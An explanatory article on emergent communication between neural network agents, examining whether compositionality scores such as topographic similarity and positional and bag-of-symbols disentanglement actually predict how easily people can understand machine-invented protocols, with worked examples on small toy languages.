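# Topographic similarity and other compositionality scores as proxies for how well people can understand machine-invented protocols

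## Machine-invented protocols and what it takes for a person to understand one

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which neural networks develop their own shared code. Researchers give two or more networks (agents) a task that requires them to pass information to each other, along with a set of symbols that have no meaning yet. Training rewards success at the task. After many rounds, the agents settle on a mapping from meanings to messages, which is called their protocol or emergent language.

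The philosopher David Lewis described signalling games in 1969 to explain how two parties can arrive at a convention. Computer scientists later simulated such games with small hand-built programs. Interest rose sharply between 2016 and 2018, when researchers began to train deep networks on the games by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward). In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications and wrote that one fundamental aim of the field is a form of communication that works both among agents and between agents and people.

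But agents can succeed at their task with a code that no human can follow. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, compare decoding one to linguistic fieldwork among aliens. The analyst does not know where one "word" stops and the next begins, what the messages refer to, or whether a symbol keeps its meaning from one message to the next. To judge how language-like a code is, researchers usually compute a compositionality score, which measures how far the messages break down into reusable parts, as human sentences do. The most common is topographic similarity, or topsim, the correlation between the distances among meanings and the distances among the messages for them. A high score may not mean that people can understand the protocol.

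### The sender-receiver game

In the simplest form of the game, a sender receives an input and writes a message, and a receiver has to act on the message. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) describes each input by attributes, such as colour, and their values, such as red. The inputs had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each. Two attributes with 100 values each make 10,000 possible inputs. If messages are three symbols long and there are 100 symbols to choose from, the sender has a million possible messages for those inputs.

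In the reconstruction game, the receiver network rebuilds an input from the message alone. In each round, the sender network turns the input into a message, one symbol at a time. The receiver reads the whole message and, for every attribute, assigns a probability to each possible value. The penalty grows as the probability on the true values falls, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it. The round succeeds if the receiver's best guess matches the input on every attribute.

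In the discrimination game, which many papers call the referential game, the receiver gets a line-up along with the message and has to pick out the target. (*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) treats both forms as referential games, one generative and one discriminative.) Lazaridou and Baroni describe an early version with photographs from some 500 categories. The sender received two pictures, one of them marked, and sent a single symbol. The receiver then had to point to the marked picture. Some later experiments used line-ups of thousands, according to Bailey, Child and Weyde's survey *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (2026). The players in *From Signals to Structure* (2026) are large language models rather than networks that start untrained. They play 200 rounds over a pool of eight objects (red or blue, circle or square, small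 or large), with four candidates in view at a time.

The two forms differ a good deal for a person trying to read the messages, because a reconstruction message has to carry the whole input, while a discrimination message only has to separate the target from the distractors (the wrong candidates), which can take very little information. Lazaridou and Baroni note that agents could tell pairs of those photographs apart with as few as two symbols, by comparing the brightness of patches. In 2018 Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni trained agents on the same kind of photographs, then tested them on blobs of random noise. The agents communicated about the noise nearly as well as about the pictures, so a dictionary that translated their code into words like "dog" and "car" would have been wrong. Chaabouni and colleagues chose reconstruction partly because protocols from the discrimination game change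 with the number and distribution of the distractors.

### Four small languages

Take a world with two attributes, colour and shape, and two values of each. Here are four protocols for its four meanings.

| | red circle | red square | blue circle | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | aa | ab | ba | bb |
| Language 2 | ac | ad | bc | bd |
| Language 3 | ac | da | cb | bd |
| Language 4 | aa | bb | ab | ba |

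A person reading Language 1 has to pay attention to each letter's position. In the first position, *a* means red and *b* means blue. In the second, *a* means circle and *b* means square. So *ab* means a red square and *ba* means a blue circle.

Language 2 needs only a dictionary, in which *a* means red, *b* blue, *c* circle and *d* square. Colour always comes first, but a reader who never noticed that would still get every message right. Language 3 has the same dictionary but no fixed order. A person can read it with the dictionary alone, but to write it they must also learn the order used in each message, because the other three messages don't show whether blue square is *bd* or *db*. A receiver network that has only received *bd* for blue square might well fail on *db*.

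In Language 4, the first letter still gives the shape, *a* for circle and *b* for square. The colour is red if the two letters match and blue if they differ, so no single letter means red.

Languages 1 to 3 are compositional: the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine. In an entangled language the reader has to take several symbols together to recover any one attribute. Language 4 is entangled only in its colours, and with two letters and two places nobody can build a protocol for four meanings that hides both attributes. It takes a larger world. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, built a thorough version for two attributes of 31 values each. If the two values are the numbers i₁ and i₂, the two symbols of the message are

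m₁ = i₁ − i₂ (mod 31)
m₂ = i₁ + i₂ (mod 31)

where "mod 31" means that the count wraps round after 31, as hours do after 12. The input (5, 3) becomes the message (2, 8). The 2 by itself leaves all 31 values of the first attribute open, and so does the 8. Together they settle everything: their sum, 10, is twice the first value, and their difference, 6, is twice the second.

In a holistic language, each message labels one whole meaning, which can't be calculated from the message's letters. In *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020) made such a language by drawing a random pair of letters, without repeats, for every combination of colour and shape. Blue square was *ia*, blue circle was *hj* and green square was *gc*. In the compositional protocol they compared it with, the same three meanings were *hf*, *hi* and *jf*.

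With only four meanings, there is almost no difference between an entangled language and a holistic one. There are 24 ways to assign the messages *aa*, *ab*, *ba* and *bb* to the meanings. Eight are compositional, like Language 1. The other sixteen follow the pattern of Language 4, in which one letter gives one attribute and the relation between the two letters gives the other. A learner might notice that relation or might just memorise the four messages.

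### Why the classical principle cannot serve as a measure

The standard statement of compositionality in philosophy and linguistics is that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on its syntactic structure and the meanings of its simple parts (*Compositionality in Language*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, trace precedents for the idea to Gottlob Frege and its modern form to Richard Montague. Linguists use the principle to explain how people can produce and interpret sentences they have never encountered.

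The principle of compositionality rules out almost nothing if "depends on" means "is a function of", because a function can be any table that pairs inputs with outputs, however arbitrary. The encyclopedia gives a perverse reading of French in which *le chien aboie* means that the dog barks, *le chat aboie* that the cat dances, and *le chat pue* that the skunk eats. The meanings are unrelated even where the sentences share words, but the list is still a function from parts to wholes, so the principle holds. Language 4 and the random code of Korbak and colleagues also satisfy it, because the rule of combination can be "look up the pair". Nefdt and Potts report a 1994 result by Wlodek Zadrozny that any semantics has a compositional encoding, but they caution that the possibility of such a treatment is no reason to adopt it.

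Kharitonov and Baroni call the standard definition of compositionality "so general as to be vacuous" for their purposes. They replace it with a narrower one, under which each symbol should refer to one and only one element of the input, whatever other symbols appear beside it. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, shows why some narrowing is unavoidable. If every input has a distinct analysis into parts, and the evaluator may choose any rule for combining them, some rule always gives a perfect result. The designer of a score therefore has to restrict the rule in advance.

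A definition restricted to lists of attributes does not work where meanings combine in other ways. In an example from Korbak and colleagues, a good cook is not simply a good person who is also a cook. The usual definition is also yes-or-no, and *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (2024) points out that human language fails it, although people consider human language largely compositional. Researchers need a graded measure to compare protocols, and the principle does not supply one.

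### What understanding looks like in people

Intelligibility is easier to define, because it can be observed in people's behaviour. An experimenter can measure learning speed by counting how many exposures people need before they answer correctly, and recall by testing them after a delay. The experimenter can also show people a message and ask for its meaning, or describe a meaning they have never seen named and ask for the message. This last test is the most demanding, because people cannot answer it from memory alone.

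A protocol can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. A patient person can learn a dozen holistic labels, recall them all a week later, and read each one correctly, but still not know how to express a thirteenth meaning. A protocol could also be easy to read but hard to write, as Language 3 suggests.

The size of the world matters too. Suppose someone has learned the first three messages of each miniature language and is asked for the message for blue square. The answer is *bb* in Language 1, *bd* in Language 2, *bd* or *db* in Language 3, and *ba* in Language 4. But in Languages 1 and 4, a person who had understood nothing could find the answer by elimination, because it is the only pair of *a* and *b* not yet in use. Kharitonov and Baroni's code has 961 messages, so elimination would barely help a learner who had seen half of them.

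### From a score to a reader

Studies of emergent language mostly measure things other than human understanding. Bailey and colleagues tabulate how 35 studies assessed compositionality. Topographic similarity and generalization, meaning success on combinations of values absent from training, each appear in 26 studies, visual inspection in 20 and other methods in 12; most studies used more than one. The other methods include positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement, which measure how far each message position, or the count of each symbol, carries information about only one attribute. Another is tree reconstruction error, the error left after trying to rebuild the messages from learned parts by a fixed rule. None of the four categories is a test of people on the protocol, unless one counts visual inspection, in which researchers study their own tables.

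The survey recommends that the field converge on topographic similarity and generalization, and work with large language models already uses topographic similarity. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) uses it as the only metric common to both of its codes, and *From Signals to Structure* treats it as the main indicator of compositional structure. However, *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) finds that the interpretation of agents' messages has been little studied.

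There is nothing wrong with using a structure score to measure structure. The trouble starts when it stands in for readability. Chaabouni and colleagues write that compositional codes are "certainly easier to read out by humans", and the evidence they offer is their own difficulty in analysing highly entangled ones. That is a reasonable thing to believe, and it may well be true. But to get from a score to a human reader, three assumptions have to hold:

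1. The score detects compositional structure.
2. Compositional structure helps learners in general.
3. What helps networks also helps people.

Any of them could fail while the others held. Bailey and colleagues list free word order and synonyms among the features that topographic similarity penalises. Human languages have both, so a protocol with a low score may still have structure. Kharitonov and Baroni's central complaint is that structure may bring no benefit if the task does not require it. Networks also differ from people in that they can use features of an image that humans cannot perceive, as Bailey and colleagues point out. A protocol could therefore describe, with perfect regularity, properties that people have no words for.

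Validating a compositionality score as a proxy for intelligibility would mean computing it for a set of protocols, teaching those protocols to people, and testing whether people learn the higher-scoring ones faster and do better at recall, reading and naming with them. Checking the score against anything else does not test this directly. Andreas calls similarity-based scores and generalization "surrogate measures" even of compositionality, so they are still less direct as measures of intelligibility. Agreement between two scores is not enough either, since both may miss the same thing.

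The choice of protocols for such a check matters as much as their number. Comparing Language 2 with a random code tests only the extremes, and almost any score would pass. Codes that agents invent can be messier. Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed one in which two of the three message positions each mainly encoded a single attribute, and the third resolved the ambiguities they left. People might partly understand such a code or find it impossible to understand, and their results on the extremes would not show which.

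## Topographic similarity

In a compositional language, a small change in meaning should produce a small change in the message. "Red circle" and "red square" share a word because they share a colour, whereas in a holistic language the labels for those two meanings may have nothing in common. Topographic similarity measures how closely differences between messages correspond to differences between meanings.

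### Origins in simulated learners

Researchers usually credit topographic similarity to Brighton and Kirby (2006), in *Understanding Linguistic Evolution by Visualizing the Emergence of Topographic Mappings*. They treated a language as a mapping from a space of meanings to a space of signals, and called the mapping topographic if nearby meanings go to nearby signals. In their simulation, a chain of learners passed a language down the generations. Each learner saw a sample of its predecessor's meaning-signal pairs and worked out signals for new meanings from the three nearest examples. The language began as a random mapping, and in the run they illustrate, it had become topographic after about 90 generations.

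Brighton and Kirby showed this in pictures and did not compute a correlation. They accepted that one overall number usefully indicates a system's state, but noted that it "conflates several properties of the system into a single measure".

Smith, Kirby and Brighton (2003), in *Iterated Learning*, had set out the whole calculation for the score three years earlier, and Smith (2003), in *Learning biases and language evolution*, traces it to work by Brighton from 2000. They used it to follow simulated languages as they changed from holistic, with a score of about 0, to perfectly compositional, with a score of 1. Smith observes that the models in which structure emerged all had a built-in bias against synonyms and homonyms, so two of the features that later caused problems for the score rarely appeared in these languages.

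### Computing the score

The calculation has five steps.

1. List every pair of meanings. With N meanings there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so four meanings give 6 pairs and the 961 meanings of Kharitonov and Baroni's code give 461,280.
2. Measure how far apart the two meanings in each pair are. The simplest choice is the Hamming distance, the number of attributes on which they differ.
3. Measure how far apart the two messages are. The usual choice is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one message into the other.
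4. Correlate the two lists of distances.
5. Shuffle the messages among the meanings many times, recompute the correlation each time, and see how often a shuffled language scores as high as the real one.

Levenshtein distance accounts for shifted symbols. The strings *abcd* and *bcda* differ in all four positions, but turning the first into the second takes only two edits, deleting the *a* at the front and adding it at the end.

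Here are the distances for the four miniature languages introduced earlier. Their messages for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square are, in order, *aa, ab, ba, bb* (Language 1), *ac, ad, bc, bd* (Language 2), *ac, da, cb, bd* (Language 3) and *aa, bb, ab, ba* (Language 4).

| Pair of meanings | Meaning distance | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 | Language 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
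| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Topographic similarity** | | **1** | **1** | **undefined** | **−0.5** |

In Languages 1 and 2, the message distances match the meaning distances exactly. In Language 4, the two pairs of meanings that differ in everything have messages that differ in only one letter. Its meaning distances and message distances both average 4/3. The products of each pair's two deviations from that average add up to −2/3, and the squared deviations in each list add up to 4/3, so the correlation is −2/3 divided by 4/3, or −0.5.

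Language 3 has no topographic similarity score because every message is two edits from every other. The list of message distances therefore doesn't vary, and the correlation formula divides zero by zero. A person can still read Language 3 with a dictionary of four entries.

The shuffling in the last step is a permutation test, often the Mantel test. Ordinary significance formulas assume independent observations, but each meaning appears in many pairs, so the distances are not independent. The test for Language 1 is small enough to do by hand. Of the 24 ways to assign its messages to the four meanings, the 8 compositional ones score 1 and the 16 that work like Language 4 score −0.5, so the average is zero. A random assignment therefore gets a perfect score one time in three, so a perfect score in a world this small could easily be due to chance.

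### The first scores for neural agents

Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues (2018), in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, brought the measure to deep networks. Their agents played a discrimination game with five candidates, drawn from 463 everyday concepts such as cats, sofas and cars. Human annotators had given each concept about 11 of 573 attributes, such as having a tail or wheels. The researchers correlated the Levenshtein distances between messages with the similarity of the concepts' attributes, then reversed the sign because similarity falls as distance rises.

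The scores were low, at 0.13 for messages of up to two symbols, 0.16 for up to five, and 0.26 for up to ten, while the agents picked the right candidate in 92% to 98.5% of training rounds. All three scores passed the permutation test. In the highest-scoring protocol, the messages for 32% of the mammals began with one pair of symbols, those for 36% of the vehicles with another, and those for 11% of the tools with a third. A reader who relied on the mammal pair to identify mammals would miss about two thirds of them.

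Some of this structure may not come from communication. Lazaridou and colleagues also looked at messages from untrained networks. These messages were useless for the game, but similar objects still got somewhat similar messages, which they attribute to neural networks' tendency to produce similar outputs for similar inputs. Shuffled messages are therefore an easy baseline to beat, and an untrained sender is a better baseline for measuring what training has added.

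A second set of agents worked from images of single objects in eight colours and five shapes. The researchers knew the attributes of every scene (floor colour, object colour, shape and location), so they could still compute the score. With 19 distractors, the score was 0.13. With one distractor, the agents succeeded almost as often, but they used only 13 messages, which did not reflect the attributes, and the score dropped to 0.006. This score still passed the significance test, but the 3,000 training images form about 4.5 million pairs, and with that many pairs even a negligible correlation can be statistically significant.

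One of these protocols scored low but would be easy for people to read, which is a problem for using the score as a guide to readability. In a version with equal numbers of each colour and shape, the agents settled on five messages that sorted the objects perfectly by colour. A person could learn that code about as fast as five colour words. It scored only 0.06 because it leaves out shape, location and floor colour, so it describes the scenes very poorly and most differences in meaning don't change the message.

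### Choosing the distances

Later studies mostly kept this method. Bailey and colleagues tabulate 26 studies that use topographic similarity, and 24 of them use Levenshtein distance between messages, counting those where Bailey and colleagues had to infer the measure. The measure of distance between meanings varies more. Twelve studies use cosine distance, 10 use Hamming distance, and the rest use something else or more than one measure.

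Cosine similarity treats each meaning as a vector (a list of numbers) and compares the directions of two vectors. In the simple worlds of most experiments, using it instead of Hamming distance makes no difference. If every meaning has the same number of attributes and each possible value has its own slot in the vector, cosine similarity is the share of attributes on which two meanings agree. The two measures can differ when concepts have unequal numbers of attributes. For example, a concept with 4 attributes and another with those 4 plus 12 more have a Hamming distance of 12 and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Two concepts with 16 attributes each, 10 of them shared, also have a Hamming distance of 12, but their cosine similarity is 0.625.

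The type of correlation can also affect the score. Smith and colleagues used the Pearson correlation, which measures how close the two lists come to a straight-line relationship. Lazaridou and colleagues used the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank orders. Suppose Language 2 had a long word for blue, so that its messages were *ac*, *ad*, *bbbc* and *bbbd*. The language is still perfectly regular, but a change of colour now takes three edits and a change of shape only one. The Pearson score falls from 1 to 0.76 and the Spearman score to 0.87, though a reader would hardly notice the longer word. According to Bailey and colleagues, Vithanage and colleagues chose Pearson in 2023 because it is differentiable, so they could train agents to raise the score directly.

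Researchers also have to decide what counts as a unit of the message. If a protocol has "words" of several symbols each, the distance between two messages can be the number of changed symbols or the number of changed words. Two studies in the survey, both by Ueda and co-workers, report both versions.

### Readable languages with low scores

Synonyms and free word order lower the score because they let messages differ while meanings stay the same. The survey's English example is "My dog is large" and "He is big, my hound". Homonyms give the same message different meanings, as in "I approached the bank", which could refer to walking to a river or asking for a loan. Negation poses the same type of problem because adding "not" is a single edit that can reverse a sentence's meaning. Bailey and colleagues cite an estimate that between 9% and 32% of English sentences contain a negation.

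How much do these features cost? The world of Kharitonov and Baroni, with two attributes of 31 values each, allows an exact answer for simple cases. One pair of meanings in sixteen has a value in common. In a language with a separate symbol for each value and a fixed order, those pairs have messages one edit apart and all other pairs have messages two edits apart, so the score is 1. Now let the sender toss a coin to decide the order of each message. In half of the pairs that share a value, the common symbol now stands in different places and the messages are two edits apart. If r is the fraction of value-sharing pairs whose messages are still only one edit apart, and p = 1/16, the expected score is approximately

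√( r(1 − p) / (1 − rp) )

With r = 1/2, this comes to 0.70. The effect is the same if every value has two interchangeable symbols and the sender chooses between them at random. Doing both gives r = 1/4.

| Language for the 961 meanings | Expected score | What a reader has to know |
|---|---|---|
| One symbol per value, fixed order | 1 | 62 dictionary entries |
| One symbol per value, random order | 0.70 | the same 62 entries |
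| Two synonyms per value, fixed order | 0.70 | 124 entries |
| Two synonyms per value, random order | 0.49 | the same 124 entries |
| Kharitonov and Baroni's entangled code | −0.07 | a rule of arithmetic |
| Random labels | about 0 | 961 separate labels |

The score does put the four dictionary languages well above the random labels, so Language 3's missing score is partly an accident of its size. But the numbers in between don't track a reader's effort. Random order costs the reader nothing and takes off 0.30. The entangled code comes out next to the random labels, although a person with a pencil could decode it and nobody would care to memorise 961 labels. (Korbak and colleagues likewise found that hand-built languages whose symbols depend on context lose topographic similarity.)

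Homonyms, by contrast, can hurt the reader as well as lower the score. If *c* meant both circle and square in Language 2, its four messages would be *ac*, *ac*, *bc* and *bc*. The score would fall to 0.5, and a reader could tell the colour but not the shape. In conversation, the situation usually shows which sense the speaker intends, but topographic similarity does not take this into account.

In *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks*, Conklin and Smith (2023) argue that a low score on the standard measures may reflect variation rather than a lack of structure. Protocols between networks often work well for new meanings but score poorly, and other researchers had concluded that those protocols were not compositional. Conklin and Smith reply that human languages are compositional and also full of variation. A language only has to encode meaning predictably enough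 for its users to generalize, and it can do this while allowing more than one way to say the same thing.

Their remedy was to measure the variation itself, using four quantities based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a choice is. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025), a study of communication among people and language models, explains three of them. Synonymy is low if each attribute value always appears as the same character in a given position. Homonymy is high if a character in a given position can stand for several values. Word order freedom is high if an attribute can appear anywhere in the message. The fourth, entanglement, is lowest when each attribute has its own position, according to *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025).

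A profile like this should be more useful to a prospective reader than one correlation, because someone with a dictionary can handle free word order but may still have trouble with homonyms. The four quantities partly overlap, though. Language 3 has no synonyms, but its messages for red things start with *a* in one case and *d* in the other, so a measure that works position by position would register synonymy as well as free order. The profile can also be hard to interpret. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* applied all four measures to protocols for two sets of images and found no clear trend across them, apart from a small fall in entanglement with one training method.

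### How English scores

If variation lowers topographic similarity, the effect should appear in a human language. Mickus, Bernard and Paperno (2020) tested this in *What Meaning-Form Correlation Has to Compose With*, where they call the same kind of measure "meaning-form correlation". They knew of no earlier study of whether the method was valid.

They began with artificial languages whose meanings each consisted of five yes-or-no concepts. They varied how many concepts a single unanalysable expression covered, how many synonyms each value had, how many meaningless symbols appeared at random places in every message, and how many paraphrases of each meaning the sample contained. They generated 50 languages for each combination. Less compositional languages scored lower, as they should. But in a linear model of the results, adding one meaningless symbol lowered the score by about 0.10, almost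 as much as merging four of the five concepts into one expression (0.11). Having three synonyms for every value lowered it by 0.14. In about 15% of the combinations that kept some compositional structure, the average result was not statistically significant.

In English, the hard part of measuring topographic similarity is finding a distance between meanings. Mickus and colleagues took dictionary definitions of 4,123 nouns and assumed that each definition means the same as its noun, so that they could compare meanings using word vectors, lists of numbers that software derives from the contexts in which words occur. The correlations between these distances and the edit distances between definitions were small. They were often 0.1 or somewhat higher with Euclidean (straight-line) distance between the vectors, and less than half that with cosine distance, although cosine distance agreed better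 with people's ratings of similarity. Dividing the edit distance by the length of the definitions made most of the correlations insignificant.

The 100 mismatched pairs of definitions that did most to lower one of the scores all involved very short definitions by synonym, such as "pilot: a steersman". Two such definitions can be only an edit or two apart even when their nouns are unrelated, because each consists of an article and a noun. Mickus and colleagues take this as a sign that the measure responds to compositionality, since a definition by synonym works like a holistic label.

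They then repeated the exercise on sentences from books, using a network that turns whole sentences into vectors. This time, dividing the edit distance by length raised the scores. Without that division, an untrained network, whose vectors don't reflect meaning, produced stronger correlations than the trained one. Both the untrained network's vectors and the edit distance grow with the number of words in the sentence, which may explain part of the effect.

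The low scores for English may come from the word vectors as much as from English itself, so they don't show that English is barely compositional or that the measure is worthless. It is safer to conclude that scores from different set-ups are not comparable. Dictionary definitions score 0.1 and Lazaridou's agents score 0.26, but this does not make the agents' protocol more language-like than English.

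In *Meaning to Form*, Pimentel, McCarthy and colleagues (2019) measured, without using distances, how much knowing a word's meaning helps to predict its sounds. They found a significant link in 87 of 106 languages, but the effect was small. Knowing the meaning reduced uncertainty about the sounds by about 5% in German and 2.5% in English and Dutch. They also compared their estimates with people's ratings of how well the forms of various English words suited their meanings, and found a weak rank correlation of 0.35. This comparison concerns the sounds of single words rather than the reading of messages, but researchers have rarely compared a form-meaning score with human judgement.

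### Images and the missing list of meanings

The second step of the calculation needs a list of attributes, and a photograph doesn't come with one. Most researchers avoid this problem by using inputs whose attributes are already known. Bailey and colleagues count 11 studies that gave the sender attribute lists directly and another 11 that used images generated from known settings. Even in these studies, the list contains the attributes that the experimenters expect the messages to describe. If the agents communicate about other features, the score will be low however orderly their protocol is.

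In three studies, the true attributes of the images were unknown. These studies used a vision network's embedding of each image as its meaning, so two images counted as close in meaning if their embeddings were close. Two of the three found that the score was then a poor predictor of generalization. The embedding is a stand-in for what the agents see, and Bouchacourt and Baroni had already shown that agents' own representations of images drift away from their inputs during training.

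In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) examined how this drift relates to topographic similarity. A sender and a receiver learned to tell photographs apart. Both used the same ready-made vision network, followed by a separate layer for each agent that changed with training. To compare two sets of representations, the researchers measured the similarities between images within each set, then computed the Spearman correlation between the two lists of similarities. This is the same calculation as topographic similarity, applied to the agents' internal representations instead of to messages.

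During training, the two agents' representations grew more alike, while both moved away from the embeddings they started from. Like Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents, they could communicate about random noise. Topographic similarity correlated strongly with the alignment between the agents (r = 0.84).

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that a receiver can match its representations to the sender's more easily if the messages are consistently structured. Topographic similarity would then be an indirect measure of how well the agents have adapted to each other. This is a hypothesis about a correlation, and a third factor could cause both the similarity and the adaptation. But if it is right, part of a high score on photographs reflects this adaptation, which does not help a person who has access to neither network.

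Adding a penalty to the training objective whenever the agents drifted from each other or from the image embeddings stopped the drift and raised topographic similarity. The agents were then tested on harder pairs of pictures that show the same things in different relations, such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree. They did no better on these than agents trained without the penalty, and they could still communicate about noise. The score rose with no sign that the messages had come to describe how the parts of a scene relate to each other.

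### Widening the measure into a family

Bailey and colleagues recommend topographic similarity but, because of such objections, also propose expanding it into a family of measures that can detect compositionality despite free word order, synonyms and similar features. They say they know of no systematic study of how the score behaves with other distances. Mickus and colleagues compared several, but on English rather than agents' protocols.

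Another measure in the family would score some of the miniature languages differently. Suppose it ignores order and counts only how many symbols must be replaced to turn one message into another. In Language 3, *ac* and *da* are then one replacement apart, because both contain *a*, while *ac* and *bd* are two apart. All six pairs now match the meaning distances, so the score goes from undefined to 1. Language 2 still scores 1. But Language 1 uses the same letters for colour and shape and relies on position to tell them apart, so *ab* and *ba* become identical and its score drops from 1 to 0, though the drop would be smaller in a larger world.

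Neither distance is correct for all four languages. Each assumes something different about what a reader may ignore, and nobody knows which assumption holds for an unfamiliar protocol. If a researcher computes the score with every distance in the family and reports the highest, a random code has several chances to look structured. The permutation test would then also have to use the highest score for each shuffled language.

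## Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement

Languages that work quite differently can have the same topographic similarity, so Chaabouni and colleagues introduced two more "opinionated" measures. Positional disentanglement, or posdis, is modelled on English phrases like "red triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second gives the shape. It is high if each position in the message carries information about only one attribute. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, is modelled on phrases like "cats and dogs", where the order makes no difference. It is high if each symbol carries information about only one attribute, wherever it appears.

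### Entropy and mutual information

Both scores use two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain something is, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a choice among four equally likely letters has 2 bits, and a letter that never changes has 0. Mutual information is the amount of uncertainty about one thing that disappears when you learn another:

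I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. In Language 1 (*aa, ab, ba, bb* for red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square), the first letter is equally likely to be *a* or *b*, so its entropy is 1 bit. The colour determines the first letter, so the mutual information between them is also 1 bit. Knowing the shape doesn't help predict the first letter, so the mutual information between those two is 0.

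### The two formulas

For posdis, take each position j in the message and call the symbol there s_j. Find the attribute that shares the most information with s_j, a₁, and the one that shares the second most, a₂. Then

posdis = average over positions of [ I(s_j; a₁) − I(s_j; a₂) ] / H(s_j)

Bosdis replaces the symbol at a position with n_v, the number of times symbol v occurs in the message:

bosdis = average over symbols of [ I(n_v; a₁) − I(n_v; a₂) ] / H(n_v)

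The subtraction lowers the score of a symbol that carries information about two attributes. Dividing by the entropy keeps each term between 0 and 1. Chaabouni and colleagues leave out positions that never vary and, in their worked examples, unused symbols.

The four miniature languages score as follows.

| | Messages | Posdis | Bosdis | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | aa, ab, ba, bb | 1 | 0 | 1 |
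| Language 2 | ac, ad, bc, bd | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Language 3 | ac, da, cb, bd | 0 | 1 | undefined |
| Language 4 | aa, bb, ab, ba | 0.5 | 1/3 | −0.5 |

Language 1 gets a bosdis of 0 although it is perfectly regular. Its four messages contain the letter *a* two, one, one and zero times. The count is therefore 2, 1 or 0 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which gives an entropy of ¼ × 2 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. Knowing the object's colour leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, because the count is equally likely to be 2 or 1 for red objects and 1 or 0 for blue ones. Colour therefore accounts for 0.5 bits. Shape also accounts for 0.5 bits, because the count is 2 or 1 for circles and 1 or 0 for squares. The difference between colour and shape is zero, and the letter *b* gives the same result.

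The cause is that *a* means red in the first position and circle in the second. A message with one *a* could mean a red square or a blue circle, depending on where the *a* appears. Any language that reuses its symbols this way will have a lower bosdis score, even if it is easy to read from left to right.

In Language 4, the counts of *a* are 2, 0, 1 and 1, so the entropy is again 1.5 bits. But now a blue object always has exactly one *a*, while a red one has two or none. Colour accounts for 1 bit and shape for 0.5, a difference of 0.5, so the score is 0.5/1.5, or one third. This entangled language therefore scores higher than a compositional one. Its posdis of 0.5 comes from shape rather than colour, since the first letter gives the shape and the second gives nothing by itself.

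Language 3 has a posdis of 0 even though its first letter identifies both the colour and the shape, since all four messages start with different letters. That letter carries 1 bit about each attribute, and posdis subtracts one from the other. A position that carried no information about either attribute would also score 0.

Kharitonov and Baroni's arithmetic code scores 0 on both measures, because neither symbol is informative by itself and the symbol counts carry equal information about the two numbers. Both measures, like topographic similarity, therefore rate it about as low as random labels.

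### What the scores take for granted

Topographic similarity can use either a list of attributes or a vision network's embeddings, but posdis and bosdis, in their usual form, need the list. Bailey and colleagues know of only two measures, generalization and topographic similarity, that researchers have managed to apply when the underlying concepts are uncertain.

The attributes should also be independent of each other. Suppose that three quarters of red things are circles and three quarters of blue things are squares. Language 1 stays the same, but its first letter now gives 0.19 bits about shape as well as 1 bit about colour. Its second letter likewise gives 0.19 bits about colour as well as 1 bit about shape, so posdis drops from 1 to 0.81. Real objects have many such correlations. For example, things with wheels tend to be made of metal.

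Neither formula measures whether the message covers every attribute. A language that used *aa* for anything red and *bb* for anything blue would score 1 on both measures while leaving out the shape. The colour-only protocol that Lazaridou and colleagues found would also score 1 on both if the colours were spread evenly over shapes and locations. A score of 1 arguably reflects how easy that protocol is to read better than its topographic similarity of 0.06 does, but a complete language would get the same score.

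Posdis also needs messages of fixed length, or at least words that start in the same place every time. In the variant of Language 2 with a long word for blue (*ac, ad, bbbc, bbbd*), the word for the shape comes second in some messages and fourth in others. If the empty places at the end of short messages are counted as a symbol, posdis falls to two thirds, while bosdis stays at 1.

The last assumption, that one symbol is one unit of meaning, affects the two scores differently. Perkins (2021), in *Neural Networks Can Understand Compositional Functions That Humans Do Not*, writes that both require messages with exactly as many symbols as there are attributes. An example from Chaabouni and colleagues shows that this is too strict for posdis. Their language describes two attributes of four values each, spelling the values of the first with two symbols (00, 01, 20 or 21) and those of the second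 with one (0, 1, 2 or 3). Posdis is still 1, because each of the first two positions is informative about the first attribute only, even though both are needed to determine its value. Bosdis is 0.42, because the same digits appear in the word for the second attribute.

A perfect posdis means that a reader could divide the message into stretches, one per attribute, and look up each stretch separately, though individual symbols may not have meanings of their own. This may be just as good for a person, since people don't expect the letters of "red" to mean anything.

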